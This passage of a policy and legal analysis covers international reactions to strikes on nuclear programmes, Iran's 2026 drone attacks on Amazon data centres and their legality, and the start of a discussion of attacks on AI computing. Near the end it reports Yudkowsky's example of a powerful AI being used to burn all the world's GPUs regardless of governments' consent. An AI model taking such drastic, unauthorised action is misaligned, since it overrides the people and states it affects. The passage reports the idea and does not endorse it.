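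Council approval, however, seems to have silenced almost all objections in 1991. In a 2005 article on the Council's ability to legitimise force, Voeten argued that governments look to it for political reassurance about the consequences of a war, especially one led by the United States, rather than for an independent legal judgement. That would explain why almost nobody asked Lord Kennet's question. A government that had accepted the war as a whole had little reason to check whether the authorisation covered each target.

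### Causes that changed together

Whether the countries were already at war is a seventh cause, missing from the table, that explains the differences as well as most of the six listed there. Iran's raid in 1980, Iraq's raids on Bushehr and the coalition's bombing in 1991 all took place during wars, and all drew almost no diplomatic reaction. Once two countries are fighting, an attack on a reactor is one raid among thousands. Other governments mostly ask for a ceasefire, and lawyers ask whether the reactor was a lawful target instead of who had the right to start the war. This may be part of the appeal of the American argument that the United States and Iran were already at war in February 2026.

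The wartime cases cannot show that the war caused the silence. Iraq did not complain in 1980 or 1991, and it denied most of its own raids on Bushehr. Most of these strikes therefore lacked either a complaint from the target or a clear claim of responsibility, which could also explain the silence. The 2007 raid met with silence too, although it took place in peacetime.

Israel's 2007 strike on Syria differed from its 1981 strike on Iraq in several ways that would each make protest less likely. Syria had hidden its reactor, had fewer friends than Iraq had in 1981, and did not ask for a vote, while Israel kept quiet. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

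Some of these causes probably also affect the reaction through others. A state that has a secret reactor or has just invaded its neighbour has good reason not to demand a public debate. If that is why Syria in 2007 and Iraq in 1980 stayed away from the Security Council, then the inspectors' record and the target's conduct mattered indirectly, by discouraging a complaint. It would be easiest to separate these causes if a state admitted to a secret reactor and demanded a vote, but none has done so, and it is hard to see why a government would.

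### Does the law make any difference?

None of the six causes is the law itself, and there is good evidence for the view that governments simply support friends and condemn enemies. In 1985 the IAEA's members declared unanimously that any attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the principles of the UN Charter, but they did nothing about the later attacks on Bushehr. Just Security also observes that several Western governments condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine but not the 2026 attack on Iran.

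The wording of governments' statements suggests a less simple explanation. The best data concern strikes on a chemical rather than a nuclear weapons programme. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons without the Security Council's authorisation. Just Security's *Mapping States’ Reactions to the U.S. Strikes Against Syria of April 2018* (2018) collected statements from 79 governments and coded each for both political support and legality. A separate Just Security post, *Mapping States’ Reactions to the Syria Strikes of April 2018* (2018), reports that the coders reviewed 133 states and argued a good deal about how to classify them.

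Only Britain clearly set out a legal basis, which it called humanitarian intervention. The coders tentatively put France and the United States in the same category, because both had only hinted at a legal case. At least 29 other governments supported the strikes without defending their legality. Germany called them "necessary and appropriate", and the Netherlands called them "understandable". The coders counted most expressions of understanding as support, so fewer governments would count as open supporters on the scale used here.

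The same thing had happened after the United States, acting alone, struck Syria in 2017. Opinio Juris' *Almost Everyone Agrees that the U.S. Strikes Against Syria are Illegal* (2017) pointed out that most governments did not share the lawyers' view that the strikes were illegal. In a comment on the piece, Adil Haque asked whether any state had actually called them legal. The closest he had seen was a description of them as "proportionate", and he could not tell whether that was a legal claim.

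The Agency for Peacebuilding's *The Military Intervention in Response to the Use of Chemical Weapons* reports that Russia's draft condemning the 2018 strikes won only three votes, with eight against and four abstentions. War on the Rocks noted that supportive governments spoke of the strikes' legitimacy rather than their legality, and suggested that this was convenient because the legal case was so weak. These governments could easily have pleased the same allies by adding that the strikes were lawful. That they didn't is some evidence against the sceptical view that they approved of what their allies had done and did not care whether it was lawful.

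An essay republished by DIPublico argues that governments that endorsed the 2017 strike in the Council were practising law, since they were explaining why they would not apply Article 2(4). That is hard to reconcile with how carefully most of them avoided discussing the law, because a government that wanted to change it would presumably have said what it thought the law was.

Governments were just as careful about Iran in June 2025, when France and Greece avoided the UN Charter's term "self-defence" and Britain would not say whether the American strikes were lawful. Diplomats like vague language, so some of this may be habit. But many of the same governments use exact legal language about Russia, and in March 2026 they voted for a resolution stating that Iran's attacks on its neighbours breached international law. They become vague when an ally's legal case is weak, so the law seems to limit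 what they will say in an ally's favour more than it determines whom they condemn.

Some governments go beyond vague statements. Macron said in 2025 that the American strikes had no legal basis, and Italy's prime minister said much the same about the 2026 war, though both countries are American allies. Colombia's president instead expressed support in 2018, telling a summit that the country backed actions to punish the use of chemical weapons, but Just Security noted that the sentence later disappeared from the text on the foreign ministry's website.

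## Do muted reactions weaken the rule against preventive strikes?

Muted reactions have probably not made preventive strikes lawful. Hardly any government has called such strikes lawful, and a government can ignore or excuse an attack without accepting a new rule. But attackers have faced little punishment for breaking the existing rule, and their lawyers now argue for very broad definitions of self-defence.

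### When silence counts as agreement

Customary law changes only when states both act differently and believe that the law allows it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Suppose several navies start searching foreign ships in waters where nobody had done so before. A new rule may form if they say that the law allows the searches and other governments agree. Navies that give no legal reason may simply be breaking the old rule.

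The International Court of Justice used this test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The Court said that a state could help change custom by relying on "a novel right or an unprecedented exception", if other states shared its view in principle. But it found that the United States had given political reasons for intervening in other countries and had not claimed a new legal right. The judges said they had no authority to attribute legal views to a government that had not put them forward itself.

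Most governments say nothing about most attacks, so whether muted reactions weaken the rule depends largely on when silence counts as agreement. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, address this in conclusion 10(3). A failure to react over time may be evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they "were in a position to react and the circumstances called for some reaction". A government that does not know who carried out an attack is hardly in a position to react, while one that hears of a skirmish between two distant countries could react but may have no reason to.

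These conditions are hard to apply to the use of force. In *Quantum of Silence*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) found that most acts and statements relevant to this area of law draw no public response. They concluded that no amount of silence has "clear doctrinal force".

The ban on force is also harder to change than most customary rules. It is part of the UN Charter, and most international lawyers consider it a peremptory rule, which states cannot set aside by agreement and only another peremptory rule can replace. Governments that want more freedom to strike first therefore usually argue that Article 51 already allows it, rather than that the ban has lapsed, and they can cite other governments' reactions as evidence for their reading.

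### The argument over al-Kibar

When Israel admitted in 2018 that it had bombed Syria's Al-Kibar reactor, two lawyers disagreed about what the lack of protest meant. Chachko called the change from the unanimous condemnation of the 1981 Osirak raid "telling". Al-Kibar was secret and close to Israel, and Syria was a hostile neighbour, so Israel could have argued more plausibly than in 1981 that it had acted at the last opportunity. She thought the muted reaction could suggest that some governments were willing to consider a right to strike first in such extreme circumstances. But she warned against concluding that they had accepted one, since Israel had never given a legal justification.

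Kevin Jon Heller replied the next day on Opinio Juris, in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence*, that the silence had no legal significance because Israel had made no legal claim for other governments to accept or reject. He relied on the Nicaragua judgment, and added that Israel might have known the raid was unlawful and gone ahead anyway. He also suspected that members of the Non-Aligned Movement had kept quiet because their silence had no legal consequences for them. The movement had rejected pre-emptive self-defence as recently as 2005, and he found it hard to believe that it would have stayed silent if Israel had claimed such a right.

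Chachko answered in the comments that conclusion 10(3) does not require the attacker to state a legal position. The Commission's commentary says that a practice may call for a reaction when it affects the silent state's interests, usually for the worse. She thought the bombing itself, or Israel's admission, might qualify. She also pointed out that Heller was guessing at the Non-Aligned Movement's motives just as she was.

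Chachko is right about the text of conclusion 10(3), but the commentary she cites does little to support her case. The bombing harmed Syria's interests most, and Syria complained. It is less clear why the raid would have called for a reaction from Peru or Kenya. Heller's view also has a practical advantage, because if Israel's critics accepted a rule by staying silent, nobody can say whether it permits bombing secret reactors, reactors in hostile countries, or any reactor that might fuel a bomb.

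Another scholar pointed out in the comments that the Non-Aligned Movement had condemned the raid almost five years after it happened. At the movement's 2012 summit, its leaders called the raid a "flagrant violation of the UN Charter". Few members may have given the wording much thought, because it was in paragraph 176 of a long document and Iran hosted the summit. The condemnation counts slightly against Heller's explanation, because Israel had still made no legal claim in 2012. It counts more against the idea that governments had come to accept such strikes, because the movement has about 120 members, including most of the Arab states that said nothing in 2007.

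### Are the open claims of 2025 and 2026 stronger precedents?

Heller's objection does not apply to the strikes on Iran. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence in letters to the Security Council, so other governments knew what they were being asked to accept. Silence after such a claim is better evidence of agreement than silence after al-Kibar.

But the attackers mostly avoided claiming a new right. In 2025 Israel described the threat as imminent, and the United States said it was helping Israel. In 2026 the United States argued that an earlier war had never ended. In the Nicaragua case the Court also said that a state that breaks a rule, but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it, tends to confirm the rule. A government that quietly accepted the American argument in 2026 may have accepted only that Iran and the United States were already at war, which would not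 commit it to a general right to bomb nuclear programmes.

However, the exceptions can grow if governments repeatedly fail to object to a definition of imminence as broad as the State Department's. Preventive strikes could then become lawful under the name of anticipatory self-defence, without anyone openly proposing to change the law. This is probably the most realistic way for muted reactions to weaken the rule.

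Muted reactions have not weakened the rule so far, because too many governments have objected. Völkerrechtsblog's *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025), a petition signed by fifteen scholars, cites a communiqué in which the Non-Aligned Movement condemned Israel's attack on the day it began. It also cites the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, whose 57 members called the attack a flagrant violation of the UN Charter. The petition is not neutral, since one signatory had represented Iran at the IAEA, but it quotes official texts.

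Such group statements overstate how far the members agree, since Panama and Somalia belong to the movement but did not condemn Israel in the Security Council. Even so, far too many states objected for anyone to say that states generally accept such attacks as lawful.

Governments friendly to the attackers in 2026 also offered little legal support. Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, said that the way the operation was carried out "does not comply with the norms", but that this had to be weighed against "the principle of reality". He was excusing a breach, which presupposes that the rule exists. Reservations about loosening Article 51, like Liberia's, also make it much harder to cite a state's vote against Iran later as consent.

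The 2025 strikes are therefore a clearer precedent than al-Kibar, but they mainly support the view that such strikes are unlawful. The 2026 war is more ambiguous as a precedent, because Iran's attacks on its neighbours gave many governments something else to condemn.

### "Illegal but legitimate"

Israeli scholars Shany and Cohen had defended the June 2025 attack as part of an existing war. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* in 2026, they described a "momentous gap" between international lawyers' broad agreement that the new war was illegal and the mild or even supportive reactions of many governments. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, had been open to calling the 2025 attack lawful. Shortly before the new war, he and two colleagues concluded that no similar justification existed for another attack.

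They accepted that friendship with the United States and hostility to Iran explained some of the gap. But they suspected that many policymakers no longer thought international law could deal with serious threats, and offered two interpretations of what might be replacing it.

On the first reading, governments thought the attack illegal but legitimate. They had reacted similarly when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, and when a West African force intervened in Liberia and later Sierra Leone, interventions that the Security Council approved afterwards. In January 2026 Iran's rulers had massacred many thousands of protesters, and they had threatened to attack neighbouring states if anyone attacked Iran. Shany and Cohen argue that many observers had stopped regarding Iran's rulers as a legitimate government. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that international law "isn't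 the only framework" for judging the war, given the "murderous nature" of the Iranian regime.

Shany and Cohen themselves give the usual objection to excusing a strike on moral grounds: leaders disagree about what is moral, and the law exists partly to stop each of them from deciding alone when to use force. A government that excuses an attack on Iran because its rulers are cruel will find it harder to object when Russia or China justifies an attack on another country the same way.

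The timing also counts against this reading, because Western governments were already excusing attacks on Iran in June 2025, seven months before the massacre. Protecting civilians was the main argument for bombing Yugoslavia, but the American ambassador did not include protecting Iranians from their government among the aims listed to the Security Council in February 2026.

The gap between lawyers and governments is also easy to exaggerate. Spain, Italy, France and Belgium all said or implied that the war was unlawful. Germany's chancellor did not call it lawful, and said only that classifying it would have little effect. Many Western governments may have agreed with the lawyers but seen no advantage in saying so, especially to an American president who threatened critics with tariffs. This explanation requires no new theory of legitimacy, and Shany and Cohen allow that it may be part of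 the reason for the muted reactions.

### A right of self-preservation

Their second reading revives the nineteenth-century doctrine that a state's first duty is to survive and that its right to do so can override its other legal obligations. Governments used it to justify preventive strikes, and also interventions in neighbouring countries whose political unrest might spread. Most lawyers think the UN Charter replaced it with the narrower right of self-defence and made the Security Council responsible for larger threats.

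Shany and Cohen see signs that the older idea survived, such as a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. They argue that Israel faced a problem the Charter does not solve. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, while arming groups around it and building missiles and a nuclear programme. The Security Council could have acted but did not, and on the strict reading of Article 51 Israel had to wait until an attack was imminent, which might have been too late.

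This is a serious argument, and restating Article 51 does not answer it, because a government that sincerely expects annihilation will not wait even if lawyers tell it to.

But Iran could use the same argument. By March 2026 two nuclear-armed states had bombed it twice in nine months and killed its supreme leader, and the Security Council had not restrained them. If a threat to survival overrides other obligations, it is hard to see why Iran should not build a bomb or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shany and Cohen find the doctrine's return "highly problematic" because any state could abuse it, and would prefer international institutions to deal with threats before they become existential.

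The doctrine also fits the facts of 2026 poorly. Shany and Cohen say the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, so the danger to Israel was less urgent than before. The United States was in no danger of destruction. Although self-preservation may describe how Israel's leaders thought, it does little to explain why Canada and Australia supported the war, since neither faced a comparable threat. The attackers still used the ordinary language of self-defence, which Shany and Cohen take as a sign that the attackers want to revise the existing order rather than abandon it.

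### The attempt to ban attacks on nuclear sites

Some governments have tried to avoid the argument about self-defence by banning attacks on nuclear sites altogether. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions protects nuclear power stations, but not research reactors like Osirak or enrichment plants like Natanz.

Members of the IAEA began trying to fill this gap after the Osirak raid. The IAEA's *Prohibition of all armed attacks against nuclear installations devoted to peaceful purposes* (1991) reprints four resolutions of its General Conference. In 1983 members declared that attacks on peaceful nuclear installations "should be explicitly prohibited", which implied that existing law did not explicitly prohibit them. In 1985 they said that any such attack violates the principles of the UN Charter, and promised that the agency would examine any attack. The 1987 text, adopted less than two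 months before Iraq bombed Bushehr, was narrower. It called for a ban on attacks that could release radiation, and left the negotiations to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

The 1985 resolution, which critics of the strikes on Iran still quote, may be weaker evidence of *opinio juris* than it looks. It urged members to adopt binding rules, so they evidently did not think their declaration was enough. It also did not address whether an attacker could plead self-defence. Argentina's delegate later recalled that an "overwhelming majority" had voted for it, so support may not have been unanimous.

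By 1990 the disagreements were public. Iran proposed a resolution recognising that the Security Council "would have to act immediately" after an attack on a safeguarded site. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1990), the American delegate said the agency had no competence to discuss the subject, and refused to prejudge what would violate the UN Charter. France also thought the IAEA was the wrong forum.

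India's proposal to protect all peaceful sites, whether or not inspectors had access to them, lost by 55 votes to 10. Argentina and Brazil, which had sponsored earlier texts, preferred India's version and voted against Iran's. Iraq voted for the resolution but objected that it covered reactors still under construction, although Israel had destroyed an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Iraq had also bombed two unfinished reactors in Iran.

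The resolution passed by 46 votes to 7, with 28 abstentions. Four months later, the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's safeguarded reactors. The IAEA's director general mentioned the bombing to the Board of Governors in February 1991, but the Board did not discuss it.

Negotiators in Geneva were trying to prevent mass destruction without giving anyone "undue military advantages". They were presumably worried that a country could shelter military assets beside a protected reactor. They never agreed on a treaty. The IAEA General Conference repeated the sentence about the UN Charter in a short decision, *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (2009).

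Iran tried again in September 2025, with Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela as co-sponsors, according to L'Orient Today. *Iran withdraws resolution on nuclear site attacks at IAEA* (Iran International, 2025) also lists Cuba. The draft strongly condemned the June attacks on Iran as "deliberate and unlawful". American allies found it harder to support because it had become a judgement on Israel and the United States instead of a general ban.

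When Iran's ambassador withdrew the draft, he complained of American pressure but also said that several members had asked him to defer it for a year. Manila Bulletin's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure* (2025) adds that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation accused the Americans of using their influence over the IAEA's budget. The American envoy, Howard Solomon, said the draft gave a "deeply inaccurate picture of recent events".

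Iran made the accusations of pressure, and it had an interest in blaming Washington if it lacked the votes. The accusations are still believable, because in 1981 the United States openly threatened to reconsider its role in the agency over Israel's membership rights.

At the next General Conference, in September 2026, Iran called for "zero tolerance" of attacks on nuclear facilities, according to PressTV's *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026). By then members could not agree even on routine business. Russia's mission said the conference adopted none of its five traditional resolutions, which cover subjects such as safeguards and nuclear safety, according to РИА Новости's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026).

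### Did condemnation change anyone's conduct?

Condemnation alone did not stop Israel or the United States from attacking nuclear programmes. Resolution 487 called on Israel to refrain from such attacks, but it attacked again in 2007, 2025 and 2026. Israel had told the Security Council in 1981 that it would "under no circumstances" let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people, and later governments kept to this policy, known as the Begin Doctrine. The United States voted for Resolution 487 but later joined both attacks on Iran.

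The rule may still have deterred some strikes, but nobody has a full list of those that governments considered and then dropped. Israel bombed a reactor in 1981 and did not bomb another until 2007, perhaps partly because it feared another condemnation, but more likely because it had few such targets. Israeli leaders later said they kept silent about the 2007 strike mainly to avoid a war with Syria, so their silence is weak evidence that they had learned from the reaction in 1981.

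The return to war in 2026 is a closer test, because it came only eight months after the first attack. Israel and the United States had seen how other governments reacted to that attack, and they launched a much larger one. The mild response may have encouraged them, since neither had faced sanctions and three European governments had gone on to restore UN sanctions against Iran. But they also believed that Iran was rebuilding its missiles and nuclear programme, and this probably mattered more to them than anything said at the UN.

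The reactions may have influenced Iran more than its attackers. Its sites were under safeguards when they were bombed, and the attackers faced no penalty. According to the Arms Control Association, President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran had other reasons to bargain over access, but a country in its position has less to gain from showing inspectors where its uranium is.

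None of this shows what stronger penalties would have done, because nobody has tried them. The main material penalty for the Osirak raid was a brief delay in delivering four jets.

A proper test would need a major arms supplier to cut off an attacker for years. For Israel that supplier is the United States, which supported the 2025 attack and then joined it. No country has similar leverage over the United States. A credible threat of an embargo might have deterred Israel, or it might have led Israel to strike sooner, while it still had American aircraft and spare parts. If Israel's leaders expected an Iranian bomb to destroy their country, they might have accepted even a complete embargo as the lesser danger, but a smaller penalty might have been enough to deter them if they were mainly taking advantage of a weakened enemy.

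## How did governments react when Iran bombed data centres in 2026?

Governments widely condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours in March 2026, but they seem to have said very little about the data centres that Iran hit. The UN Security Council's resolution on the attacks listed airports, energy installations and food supplies, but did not mention data centres. Lawyers paid more attention to the data centre strikes. Several thought these strikes were probably unlawful, though they disagreed about what would make a data centre a lawful target.

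### What Iran hit

On 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon said in a statement that a drone had also landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the strikes as the first documented case of an armed force deliberately attacking commercial data centres.

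Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported outages (Abuwasel, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*). The disruption looked local and limited at first, but some Amazon services in the two countries were still down on 11 March (Desmarais, 2026, *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*). At the end of April, Amazon was still telling customers that its Emirati data centres could not reliably run their applications. In September, it said it could not restore access to the data at two of the three damaged sites (ABC News, 2026, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*). Customers who had kept no copies elsewhere had presumably lost that data permanently.

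Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an Iranian news agency as saying Iran deliberately hit the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in helping the enemy's military and intelligence services. Iranian state media also said the American military was using AI systems hosted by Amazon, such as Anthropic's Claude, to analyse intelligence and simulate battles. Several news organisations had reported that the military used Claude during the strikes on Iran, but there is no public evidence that it ran on computers in the Gulf.

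About ten days after the first strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of 29 "enemy technology infrastructure" targets in the region, including sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). On 31 March Iranian state media threatened a longer list of American companies. A drone hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain the next day, and on 2 April Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to Georgia Tech (2026).

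Iran fired missiles at an Amazon data centre in Bahrain again on 21 July. According to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), Iran gave two reasons: Amazon provides computing for American military intelligence, and the attack was retaliation for a reported American strike on the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin.

American and Israeli forces bombed data centres too, hitting at least two in Tehran on 5 March, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026). Georgia Tech cites a press report that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah six days later.

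### What governments said about the data centres

On 11 March, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2817, which deplored Iran's targeting of airports, energy installations, "objects necessary for food production and distribution", and "critical civilian infrastructure". The resolution does not mention data centres, cloud computing or digital services. When it was adopted, Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates had been out of order for ten days, and a data centre in Bahrain, which drafted the resolution, had also been damaged.

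The phrase "critical civilian infrastructure" may have been meant to include data centres. Regulations in the European Union, Britain and the United States already class them as critical or essential infrastructure, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from RUSI, a London defence institute. But the sponsors mentioned food distribution explicitly and could easily have mentioned data centres too.

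Other official statements were just as general. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Welcomes UN Security Council Adoption of Resolution Condemning Iran’s Attacks* (2026) refers to missile and drone attacks on the Emirates, its Gulf neighbours and Jordan. The African Union Commission was more specific, but the targets it singled out were energy and transport infrastructure, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council resolution condemns Iran attacks on Gulf nations*. The explanations of vote that journalists and the UN reported were about who had started the war, who had written the drafts and how far self-defence extends.

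This is weak evidence that governments were silent. Gulf ministries issued many statements during the war, and a minister or delegate may have protested about the data centres in a speech that few people noticed. A safer conclusion is that no such protest became prominent. By contrast, the drone strike on the Barakah nuclear plant in May prompted an emergency response from the Council.

Governments most likely paid little attention to the data centre strikes because Iran was hitting so much else. It launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and Georgia Tech counts only four that struck data centres, a small share of those that hit civilian targets such as airports and hotels. Governments that had already condemned all of Iran's attacks on its neighbours also had little to gain by condemning these four separately.

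Some governments may have had reasons to avoid the subject. Gulf rulers had spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and complaining publicly about attacks on data centres would have drawn investors' attention to the danger. It would also have raised questions about whether foreign armed forces used the sites. The United States could not easily argue that data centres were off limits, since it and Israel had reportedly bombed some in Tehran. These motives are guesses, and no official is known to have admitted to any of them.

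The reactions are also weak evidence of how governments would judge an attack meant to hold back AI. Iran was retaliating in a war that others had started, against countries that had not attacked it. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to impose costs on America's Gulf allies, disrupt daily life and warn anyone who supports the American military. Although Iran complained about the American military's use of AI, it did not claim to be trying to stop anyone from developing more advanced systems. The damaged sites mostly made news because banking and taxi apps stopped working. Governments that condemned Iran in March were objecting to an attack on bystander countries, and would probably have objected even if the drones had hit only warehouses.

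### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The UN Charter governs whether Iran could attack the Emirates at all, while the law of armed conflict governs which buildings it could hit. The law of armed conflict binds the aggressor and the victim equally, and it allowed Iran to attack a data centre only if the centre was a "military objective".

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out the two conditions a building must meet to count as a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty, but the definition binds them as customary law.

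A data centre meets the first condition if it processes intelligence for an army, but not if it holds only the personnel files of park rangers. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon are not enough, because the particular building has to be doing military work or be about to. An attacker also cannot rely on a military AI model having been trained in a building that no longer has any role in running or updating it.

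No public evidence shows that any armed force was using the three Amazon sites. The United States normally requires its contractors to keep government data on American soil or on military premises, so storing it in a commercial data centre in Dubai would have needed special permission. Just Security thought a military was more likely to use such a site to run AI systems than to store data, because computers near the fighting respond faster, but it found no reports of this either.

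Iran's own explanation also counts against it. An attacker must find out what a building is used for before bombing it and, on the prevailing view, treat it as civilian if in doubt. Iran instead said it had struck the sites to identify their role. RUSI thought it "highly unlikely" that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using them. In July, Iran gave retaliation for Darkhovin as its reason, but an American attack on a reactor does not make a data centre in Bahrain a military objective.

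Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Desmarais that the strike was very likely unlawful because the site was probably purely civilian. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) was more cautious. It accepted that there is a serious case for treating a data centre as a military objective if it really supports intelligence work or AI-assisted targeting, but not that this made these strikes lawful.

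A data centre that provably serves both soldiers and civilians is a harder case. Suppose a tenth of its servers process targeting data for an army and the rest belong to banks and hospitals. The whole building can then become a military objective, according to the view that the lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz described to The Intercept (2026) as dominant. The attack must still be proportionate, meaning the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

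Lawyers disagree about what belongs in that calculation. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker can ignore the civilian servers inside the building, because no bomb could destroy the military ones and spare the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count them and must look for a more precise method, such as a cyber operation. Both sides would count likely deaths, including the foreseeable deaths of patients whose hospital lost its systems. Neither would count mere inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working, which was most of the reported harm in March.

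The American view is therefore more useful to Iran. If Iran could prove that the American military was using an Amazon data centre in the Gulf, the United States would find it hard, under its own legal position, to object to the loss of the civilian servers.

Moffet and Travers take a much stricter view, arguing that attacks on data centres are generally prohibited and that Iran's were probably war crimes. Even if a military were using the building, they say, an attack could be indiscriminate because a missile cannot hit only the military servers. They also warn that hospitals, water plants and electricity networks may depend on the same machines. They had too little information to judge the bombing of data centres in Tehran, but thought it may have been unlawful for the same reasons.

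The warning about hospitals and water is persuasive, but the argument about indiscriminate attacks seems to go too far. Armies often bomb buildings that they can only destroy whole, and most lawyers judge such attacks by asking whether the civilian harm was excessive. If sharing a building with civilians were enough to protect a military computer, armies would have a strong incentive to put all their computers in commercial data centres.

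Other lawyers reject the idea that a data centre is a single object. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute at the American military academy at West Point, argues that an attacker has to assess the building, the servers and the data separately. The digital rights group SMEX holds that data centres should not be lawful targets. Michael Schmitt wrote in Just Security in July that continued civilian use does not protect a facility from every attack, but that a remote connection to military action does not make it a target.

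Abuwasel thinks Amazon is unlikely to get compensation from Iran. He cites a case from the Spanish-American War of 1898, when the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables to disrupt Spanish military messages. In 1923 arbitrators ruled that the United States owed the company nothing, because cutting the cables had been a legitimate act of war. But the cable company's contract required it to carry Spanish government messages, whereas nobody has shown that Amazon's damaged sites carried military data. If Iran's strikes were unlawful, the 1923 ruling is a poor precedent for refusing to pay.

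### Attempts to protect data centres

No treaty gives data centres special protection, and none of the efforts under way would do so soon. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that UN expert groups have agreed since 2015 on norms against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. But these norms are not binding, and they cover cyber operations rather than missiles.

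The Red Cross is developing a "digital emblem", an electronic marker that would identify the systems of hospitals and aid organisations as protected, as a red cross does on an ambulance. Engineers began work on a technical standard in 2025, and a prototype followed in July 2026. Hickey and colleagues point out that the emblem may not help with computers that serve both civilians and an army.

UNIDIR hopes that governments will discuss protecting shared infrastructure in a new UN forum on digital security, and is working with the UN human rights office on voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. It also warns that an army's computing may be spread across neutral countries, which could tempt its enemies to attack there. Governments outside a war therefore have a direct interest in the rules. Even so, James Shires, who co-directs a British think tank, told Desmarais that an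 agreement banning such attacks was "unlikely" while some states were willing to carry them out. Governments have failed since the 1980s to agree on a similar treaty for nuclear sites.

A government can reduce the danger to civilians without its enemies' agreement by keeping military data out of commercial buildings. South Korea has a separate data centre for its armed forces, so when North Korea attacked it, civilian services were unaffected. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that peacetime choices about where to put data centres and how to protect them may decide how much danger civilians face in a war. But separation is expensive, and armed forces rent commercial computing partly because they cannot match it themselves.

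By the autumn two more governments were bombing data centres. From late September Russia damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies in Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry called this "a forced digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox.'* (2026). The ministry also said that strikes on four of the sites were meant to disrupt Ukraine's communications, military logistics and control of its troops, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026). The "detox" remark undermines this military justification because it suggests that Russia also meant to cut off civilians.

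Ukraine hit back in October at data centres belonging to the technology company Yandex, the bank Sberbank and the social network VKontakte. President Volodymyr Zelensky presented this as a response in kind and told reporters he could not give all the details. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examined four major legal questions that the two countries' attacks raised.

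One of the Yandex sites housed two of the company's three supercomputers. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes had set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Zelensky had not said that the strikes were meant to slow Russia's AI development.

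## How would other governments react to a strike on AI computing?

No government has admitted to attacking a data centre to hold back another country's AI, so any forecast has to rely on how governments reacted to attacks on nuclear programmes. Judging by those reactions, governments would mostly ignore secret sabotage of a single AI project. If the United States openly bombed Chinese data centres, or China bombed American ones, other governments would split largely along existing alliances and the Security Council could not act. An attempt to disable AI computing everywhere would probably provoke the widest condemnation, because almost every country would lose something. Governments would be most willing to accept force that upheld a widely ratified treaty, but no such treaty exists.

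### Proposals for attacking AI computing

The best-known proposals come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects AI much smarter than people to kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that whoever first built a powerful AI safely would also have to stop everyone else from building a deadly one. His example was using the AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train and run AI models. He said he was not advocating this, and offered it as a stand-in to indicate roughly how powerful such an AI would have to be. In the example, other governments' chips would burn whether or not they agreed.

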